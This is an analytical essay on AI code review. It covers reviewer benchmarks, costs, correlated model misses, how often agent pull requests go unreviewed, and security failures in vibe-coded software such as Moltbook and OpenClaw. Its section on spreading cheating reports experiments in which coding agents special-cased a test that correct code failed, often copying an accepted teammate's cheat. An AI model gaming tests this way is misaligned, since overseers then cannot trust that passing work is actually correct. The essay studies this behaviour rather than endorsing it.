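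The benchmark contains only bugs that people missed, so their score on it had to be zero. According to Sashiko's documentation, finding half of these bugs is therefore in some sense already above the human level, but the score leaves out how many of the bugs people catch the AI would also find. Suppose 100 flaws arrive for review, people catch 60, and an AI reviewer finds 30 (75%) of the 40 they missed. If it would also have found 48 of the 60 that people caught, its total is 78 and it beats them, but if it would have found only 12, its total is 42 and it does worse.

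*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* cites results from c-CRAB, a benchmark built from human review comments, which cover issues that people did notice. Single AI tools found 20% to 32% of those issues, and four tools together found 41.5%. The best tool on another benchmark, Code Review Bench, scored between 73% and 77%. The tools, models and kinds of issue differ from those in the vulnerability test, and many human comments are about readability. Even so, a tool that does well on bugs people missed won't necessarily do well on bugs they would have caught.

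The same paper tested three AI reviewers on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a particular codebase. The reviewers could read the whole codebase, yet they raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised. They did best at spotting outdated instructions, which they could compare with the code. Most of the other concerns depended on things the developers knew but hadn't written down.

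### What a review costs

A review by a current model takes minutes and usually costs less than a few dollars. Half an hour of a developer's time costs $50 at the $100 an hour that Haynes assumed. The time people spend reading the model's comments costs more than the review itself.

Yang and colleagues also gave the agents versions of the changes with the known vulnerability repaired. Claude Opus 5.5 still reported an average of 2.2 findings per change. Some of these may be real faults, as the researchers didn't measure how many were correct. At that rate, 1,000 changes would cost $440 in model use and produce 2,200 findings. If a developer needs five minutes to judge each one, which is an invented figure, that takes 183 hours. Reading all 1,000 changes for half an hour each would take 500 hours, so the AI review saves time, but much less than you might expect from its price.

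Spending more on an AI review can help, but it doesn't always. Anthropic's Defending Code, which runs a model through a longer security review, raised Opus 5.5's catch rate by 7.7 percentage points at about ten times the cost. OpenAI's Codex Security cost five times as much as a plain review by GPT-5.6 sol, but its catch rate was 8.3 points lower, mostly because it more often reported nothing.

The quality of the existing code also affects the price. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues ran a fixed set of four review agents and one repair agent on 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 codebases, using three models. They scored the files with CodeHealth, a scale from 1 to 10 that gives lower scores to code with problems such as deeply nested or duplicated logic. Each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for. That works out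 to about 22% to 35% fewer tokens for a typical healthy file, which scores 9.7, than for a typical unhealthy one, which scores 2.8.

Agents took more steps to review unhealthy code but didn't write more comments about it. The extra cost was linked to the size of the files rather than the number of changed lines, and once the researchers allowed for file size, code health was no longer associated with cost. Splitting up large files may therefore save money, but raising the code health score in other ways may not. The researchers registered their plan before the analysis, but after the review agents had started running. One of the researchers works at CodeScene, which makes the code health metric. A 35% saving on a 44-cent review is 15 cents, so cheaper AI review is a minor reason to tidy up code.

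### Do the author and the reviewer make the same mistakes?

In 928 of the conversations that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent reviewed code written by an agent, and in 94% of these the same agent did both. Osmani and others object that such a reviewer will miss whatever the author missed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this happens because models from one family learn from much the same data, so if one misses a flaw, the other very likely will too. Without a written specification, the reviewer can also only compare the code with itself.

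Monperrus proposes that separate agents check each change, but they are probably less independent than he needs. In the vulnerability test, Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3, which come from three different companies, each missed about a quarter of the 265 flaws. If their misses were independent, the three models would have had only three or four misses in common, but they had 27. All eight models in the test missed the same 23 flaws, when fewer than one would be expected if their misses were independent.

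Similar training could explain this, but so could difficulty, since a flaw that is hard for one reviewer to find is often hard for all of them, including people. Errors by the grading model might also contribute. Whatever the cause, adding the other five models to the leading three raised the number of flaws found only from 238 to 242.

Models from the same company also stop many of the same wrong patches. Of the 55 wrong Django patches, Opus 5.5 at medium effort stopped 29 and Haiku 5.5 at high effort stopped 27. They had 22 patches in common, compared with about 14 expected from independent reviewers. Together they stopped 34, five more than Opus alone, and adding Haiku cost less than a cent per review.

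*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. When Opus reviewed them in a new session, without the conversation that produced them, the improvement over reviewing them in the original session was not statistically significant. One review by Opus plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. A small, cheap model from another company was no improvement.

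Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the different model may have helped because it was a better reviewer. The records are also doubtful. Song threw out one set of same-model reviews after finding most of its text inside the script that had written the files, and couldn't verify the rest. The experiment gives a team some reason to choose a capable reviewer from another company, but little reason to expect much from just opening a new session.

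Familiarity with the code can be a disadvantage. Django's real repairs are public, and Opus 5.5 could often recite them. In reviews where it seemed to rely on that memory, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may accept a patch because the patch resembles the repair it remembers, though the patches in those reviews may also have been harder to judge.

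### Cheating that spreads between agents

A reviewer's mistake can affect later work if other agents learn from what it approved. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions to report such problems and not to special-case the test.

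Among agents running on GPT-5.6 luna, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% when they worked in teams and could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In one experiment, Vaid added an AI reviewer that ran on the same model as the workers. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so sharing a model didn't prevent it from catching this fault. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated anyway.

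These experiments tested deliberate rule-breaking, so they don't measure how often a reviewer would miss an unintentional mistake in code written by the same model. A cheat that special-cases a test is probably easier to recognise than a missing ownership check. The results suggest that rejecting bad code isn't enough if other agents can still read it, and that a wrong approval may do more damage than the one flaw it lets through. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected work from the shared record would help. Models also differ in whether they copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 was exposed to an accepted cheat 84 times and never copied it.

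### Better than a hurried person?

Teams considering AI review often have no careful human reviewer to replace. Over the past year, 55% of patches sent to the Linux kernel got no response, according to figures that Wu, Ni and colleagues cite. Human reviewers often don't look for security flaws unless asked, while an AI reviewer can look for them in every change.

Current models also find serious flaws that people and older tools missed, as Claude did while proving properties of open-source libraries. In the vulnerability test, Yang and colleagues found no clear sign that flaws that had survived longer were harder for the models to find. This is good evidence that models can recognise flaws people overlook, but weaker evidence about routine review, because searches for old bugs are judged by what they find and nobody knows how many bugs they miss. These searches can also take days for a single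 program.

A good AI reviewer probably catches more flaws than a team that would otherwise skim or skip the review. No study has yet compared AI reviewers with careful human readers on the same realistic set of changes. To do so, researchers could take several hundred recent changes from private codebases, so that no model would have seen the fixes in training. Some changes would contain planted flaws, including broken access rules, and many would contain none. The researchers would assign each change at random to a developer with the usual amount of time, a developer with time to read closely, an AI reviewer alone, or an AI reviewer followed by a developer. They could then measure, as *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) recommends, whether the final program is more correct, counting any new faults that the review introduced.

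They would also need to record which flaws each reviewer found. Suppose the AI reviewer catches 75 of 100 dangerous flaws and a careful human reviewer catches 60. If the human catches only 5 of the 25 flaws that the AI missed, removing the human raises the number of flaws released from 20 to 25. If the human catches 20 of them, removing the human raises the number from 5 to 25.

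## What happens when review is skipped

Some teams use no human or AI review, and many more skip both for some changes. Estimates of how often agents' pull requests go unreviewed range from under 2% to 79%, even though anyone can look up the record of a public pull request on GitHub.

### How many changes go unreviewed

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. In projects for which the study also had human-written pull requests, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of the human ones. In the remaining projects, the share for agents works out to 74%. Many of those projects may belong to one person with no colleague to ask for a review, so the 61% partly reflects where people use agents.

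Those figures count reviews by AI tools as reviews. If only human comments count, about 70% of pull requests went unreviewed, whether written by agents or people, in projects that had both. In those projects, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, started from the same collection of popular projects and got very different results. Of the merged pull requests that developers made with an agent and opened under their own names, 79% had no comment or review from anyone else. The share was under 2% when the agent opened the pull request from its own bot account. The study excluded comments and reviews by whoever opened the pull request, so a developer who checked the agent's work counted as a reviewer only if the bot had opened it. This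 rule probably explains some of the gap.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agent changes that went unreviewed fell from over 50% to between 12% and 14%. They pooled all projects, so the largest ones dominate these figures. Counting each project equally and including the early months gives an average of 34.5% unreviewed.

| Pull requests | What counts as unreviewed | Agents | People |
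|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all popular projects | No recorded review by a person or an AI | 61% | Not measured |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | No recorded review by a person or an AI | 29% | 35% |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | No recorded human comment | 70% | 69% |
| Gao and colleagues, merged | No human feedback except from whoever opened it | 79% under a developer's name, 2% from bot accounts | 20% |
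| Agarwal and colleagues, merged, average project | No human review | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged, early 2026 | No human review | 12% to 14% | 14% |

Whether agent-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones depends on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer. In the average project that Agarwal and colleagues studied, only that developer examined 40.1% of merged agent changes, and someone else took part in reviewing another 25.4%. For human-written changes, someone other than the author took part in reviewing 48%. The share of agent changes with independent review is 65.5% if the agent counts as the author and the developer as its reviewer, but 25.4% if the agent is only a tool and the developer was checking their own work.

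The lower figure seems the better guide for a flaw like the shop's invoice leak, because a developer who forgot to ask for an ownership check is unlikely to notice that it's missing.

None of these studies can detect whether someone read a change without commenting on it. A maintainer who studies a change for half an hour and then merges it without comment leaves the same record as one who merges it after a glance. Duma and colleagues counted both changes as unreviewed, but counted "LGTM" (short for "looks good to me") as human review.

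Merge times are a rough indication of how much review a change received, partly because some developers may have read the code before they opened the pull request. In May 2025, the median agent change in the Agarwal data was merged about 20 minutes after it was opened, long enough to read some 130 lines at 400 lines an hour. By early 2026, the median had risen to two or three hours.

### What developers say they check

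Most company code is private, so evidence about it comes from surveys, mainly by firms that have a related product to sell. Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025. In its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 48% said they always check AI-written code before committing it (saving it to the project's history).

Of the developers surveyed, 48% "completely" agreed that they always check. Another 27% somewhat agreed, 11% were neutral and 14% disagreed. Those who somewhat agreed presumably check most of the time, so the share who often skip checking may be much closer to 14% than to the headline's 52%. The question also covered only developers' own checks, not review by a colleague.

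Understanding AI-written code is separate from reviewing it. *Blind Trust in AI* (Hicklen, 2025) reports that 59% of developers in a survey of 800 software professionals said they use AI-written code they don't fully understand. But developers also use outside libraries they have never read, and someone else on the team may understand the AI-written code.

Managers describe similar habits. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 62% of technology leaders said their teams ship AI-written code without checking it line by line. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies with mission-critical software, which found that 35% of AI-written code reaches customers before the engineers fully understand it. Undo, which ran that survey, sells debugging tools. Managers also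 may not know how closely their engineers read the code.

### Software built without reading the code

The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site and within minutes found a way to read and change its entire database (*Hacking Moltbook*).

Moltbook used Supabase, a service that lets a web page query a database directly. The page contains a key that any visitor can copy. This is safe as long as the database itself decides which rows each visitor may see, a protection called row-level security. If the online shop used Supabase, it could protect its invoices like this:

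```sql
alter table invoices enable row level security;
create policy own_invoices on invoices
  for select using (customer_id = auth.uid());
```

The first line blocks visitors from reading the table, and the rest lets each customer read their own invoices. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave access to everything. Wiz could see 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private conversations, and about 1.5 million access tokens, each of which allowed a stranger to take over an agent's account. Some of the conversations contained users' keys for OpenAI's services. Visitors could also edit posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions for the agents that read them.

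Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same security flaw. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed and reported no theft by anyone else.

A public key in a Supabase page is normal, so a reviewer who read only the website's code might have approved it. Checking which rule protects each table would have revealed the problem quickly. Wiz also suggests that hosting platforms could scan for such settings automatically.

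The founder's statement doesn't rule out that he read some of the code, but Wiz researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that the app was vibe-coded "with zero human touch." Nagli added that Wiz had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded apps. It isn't possible to calculate a rate from this without knowing how many apps Wiz examined. People who write code by hand also forget to protect their databases.

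OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people command through chat apps, has had more than 300 security advisories. Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that OpenClaw appears to be heavily vibe-coded. This is weaker evidence of skipped review than Moltbook's case, because OpenClaw's maintainers may have read some changes closely.

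In one of OpenClaw's flaws, an owner could restrict the assistant to a list of approved people, but if the list was empty, anyone with access to that chat service could give it orders. A few lines are enough to make this mistake:

```python
def may_give_orders(sender, approved):
    if approved and sender not in approved:
        return False
    return True
```

When `approved` is empty, Python skips the check and the function returns `True` for everyone, although the owner meant an empty list to approve nobody. Tests with one approved sender and one stranger would pass as long as the list wasn't empty. The safe version is a single line, `return sender in approved`.

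Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public list of vulnerabilities in AI-written code, includes this flaw and others like it. The last column of the table below is a judgement based on the flaws' short public descriptions, because nobody has tested reviewers on them.

| Software | Flaw | What an attacker could do | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | An empty list of approved people lets everyone in | Give the assistant orders | A test with an empty list |
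| OpenClaw | The program accepts a sender's display name as proof of identity | Change their name to an approved ID | A reviewer who asks who can change the name |
| OpenClaw | The program builds a file's location from outside text | Write files outside the intended folder | Static analysis, or a reviewer who traces the text |
| MyTube | A visitor can register a passkey without logging in | Become an administrator | A reviewer who asks who may register one |
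| Anchorr | A settings page displays Discord users' text unsafely | Steal the program's passwords and keys | Static analysis, or a reviewer who traces the text |

These descriptions explain what an attacker could do, not whether anyone has done it. Ordinary review also wouldn't catch every flaw on the list. One flaw, in the encryption library wolfSSL, lets an attacker with physical access to a chip compromise its keys by disturbing the chip at the right moment, an attack few general programmers would think of.

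### Tracing vulnerabilities back to AI

The Georgia Tech team starts from a published vulnerability and looks for the change that fixed it. It then uses the project's history to find the change that introduced the faulty lines. If that change carries the signature of an AI tool, the team uses a language model to investigate the vulnerability and assess whether the AI-written code caused it.

The team linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them of high or critical severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

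The method misses many cases. The team scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% came with a fix, and without a fix the team had nothing to trace. When a fix only adds lines, such as a forgotten check, there may be no faulty line to trace. Many developers also remove the AI tool's signature. Of OpenClaw's 300 or more advisories, the team could confidently link only about 20 to AI. Based on projects like this, Hanqing Zhao estimated that the true number of cases was 5 to 10 times as high as the number found. With 74 cases known when he spoke, that would be 370 to 740.

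OpenClaw also makes the monthly rise hard to interpret. It accounted for more than a quarter of the 74 cases, and its listed advisories concern versions from February and March 2026. Part of the rise may therefore come from researchers examining one popular project. The count can also be too high because a change with an AI signature may contain lines that a person wrote.

The list also doesn't separate reviewed code from unreviewed code. A flaw like the one in Cloudflare's login library would qualify for the list, even though experts had read every line of the library.

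*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a much larger study, suggests the opposite. It searched 180 million code repositories for changes by agents and traced later bug fixes back to the changes that came before them. Agents' changes preceded human bug fixes less often than their share of all changes would predict if agents were as error-prone as people. Developers also reverted changes by Claude Code and Aider less often than human ones, though they reverted those by OpenHands slightly more often.

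The researchers think this is because developers give these agents mostly maintenance work and bug fixes, so the result doesn't prove that agents write safer code. The analysis also covers bugs in general, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that repairs always rise in proportion to the amount of AI-written code.

### Outages and coincidence

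In March 2026, news reports linked outages at Amazon since late 2025 to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied introducing the senior sign-off rule that Ars Technica described.

Qodo, which sells AI code review, quotes Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell as saying that safeguards around AI coding tools were "not yet fully established." This is an admission about Amazon's safeguards, but it doesn't show what caused any particular outage. The outages were not security breaches, so they are poor evidence about the security risk of skipping review.

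AI-related incidents appear to be very common. In Undo's survey, 81% of leaders said their organisation had suffered an incident linked to AI coding tools within six months. In a March 2026 survey for Qodo, 89% of 500 engineers and engineering leaders reported at least one AI-related incident, and a quarter reported a complete outage caused by AI-written code.

Such numbers would be high even if AI-written code were exactly as reliable as human code. Sonar's respondents said that AI wrote or substantially helped with 42% of their code. Suppose a company has three incidents in six months, and each has a 42% chance of involving AI-assisted code simply because there is so much of it. The chance that at least one does is

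*1 − 0.58³ = 80%.*

This is almost exactly Undo's figure. With ten incidents, the chance is over 99%. To show that AI made things worse, a survey would need to compare the number of incidents with the number the same companies would have had without it. In New Relic's report, 78% of respondents did report more incidents, but that could be because companies ship more changes with AI.

### The comparison nobody has made

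A missing database rule clearly caused Moltbook's data exposure, and a simple check would have prevented it. The outage surveys show only that AI use and incidents occur together. Neither kind of evidence shows how many flaws a typical team adds by skipping review. To find out, researchers need to compare similar projects, or similar changes, with and without review.

Ordinary project records can't provide this comparison because teams choose what to skip. In the Agarwal data, among projects that merged some changes without review, nobody reviewed 69% of the agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code, or 25% of their bug fixes. Suppose 10% of a team's difficult changes contain a flaw and reviewers catch half of these, leaving 5%. If the team doesn't review its simple changes and 2% of them contain a flaw, the reviewed changes will be more than twice as likely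 to contain a flaw as the unreviewed ones, even though review halved their flaws.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Sonar reports that users of its checking tool are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-written code. Companies that buy such a tool may also write more tests or employ more security staff, so the tool may account for only part of the difference.

A team could avoid this bias by choosing at random which changes to review. Security specialists could then check both the reviewed and unreviewed changes for remaining flaws while the team kept the new features switched off for customers. Suppose 4% of changes contain a dangerous flaw and review catches half of those flaws. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the trial would need about 1,140 changes in each group. At two hours per change, the specialists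 would need about 4,560 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. Few teams could do this alone, but several large companies could share it.

### From a released flaw to an attack

A flaw in released code leads to a breach only if an attacker finds and uses it before the owner fixes it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly vulnerabilities are found and exploited. Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

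This count also includes old flaws in human-written code that AI tools are finding, and some entries describe flaws that don't exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 vulnerabilities published from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws still reached the US government's official database, one of them with the maximum severity score of 10.

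Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company VulnCheck that attackers use only around 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, a share little changed from before. With the total doubling and the share steady, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, to about 1,400 for 100,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 700 for the 2025 total. The records mostly cover software that many organisations install. A hole in one company's own website, like the shop's invoice page, usually gets no entry, so the 1.4% figure is weak evidence of how often attackers use such holes.

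Turning a known flaw into a working attack has become cheap. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. The work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. Each exploit gives an attacker who already has ordinary user access to a machine full control over it. The exploits don't work on machines with the fixes installed, but teams can no longer leave a published flaw unfixed for a few weeks on the assumption that attacking it takes rare skill.

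Fixes are not keeping up with discoveries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of AI discoveries: 217 were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers that were not marked as fixed. Maintainers may have fixed some of these without anyone updating the ledger. Hendrix and Faler write that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install fixes.

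They also suggest that rushed repairs contributed to a series of outages at large organisations in November. This is plausible, because a rushed repair is a code change and can introduce a new fault if nobody checks it. However, the companies and the government said they had no evidence that the outages were connected.

A team that ships code without reading it may have to learn how the code works during an emergency. Wiz reported Moltbook's exposed database at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. The site's first repair, 83 minutes later, closed the tables that held the agents' tokens and their owners' email addresses but left the private messages open. A second repair closed those, but Wiz then found that visitors could still edit posts. After a third repair, Wiz found three more exposed tables, one of which held over 29,000 email addresses. Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00, less than three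 hours after the report, with Wiz checking the repairs throughout.
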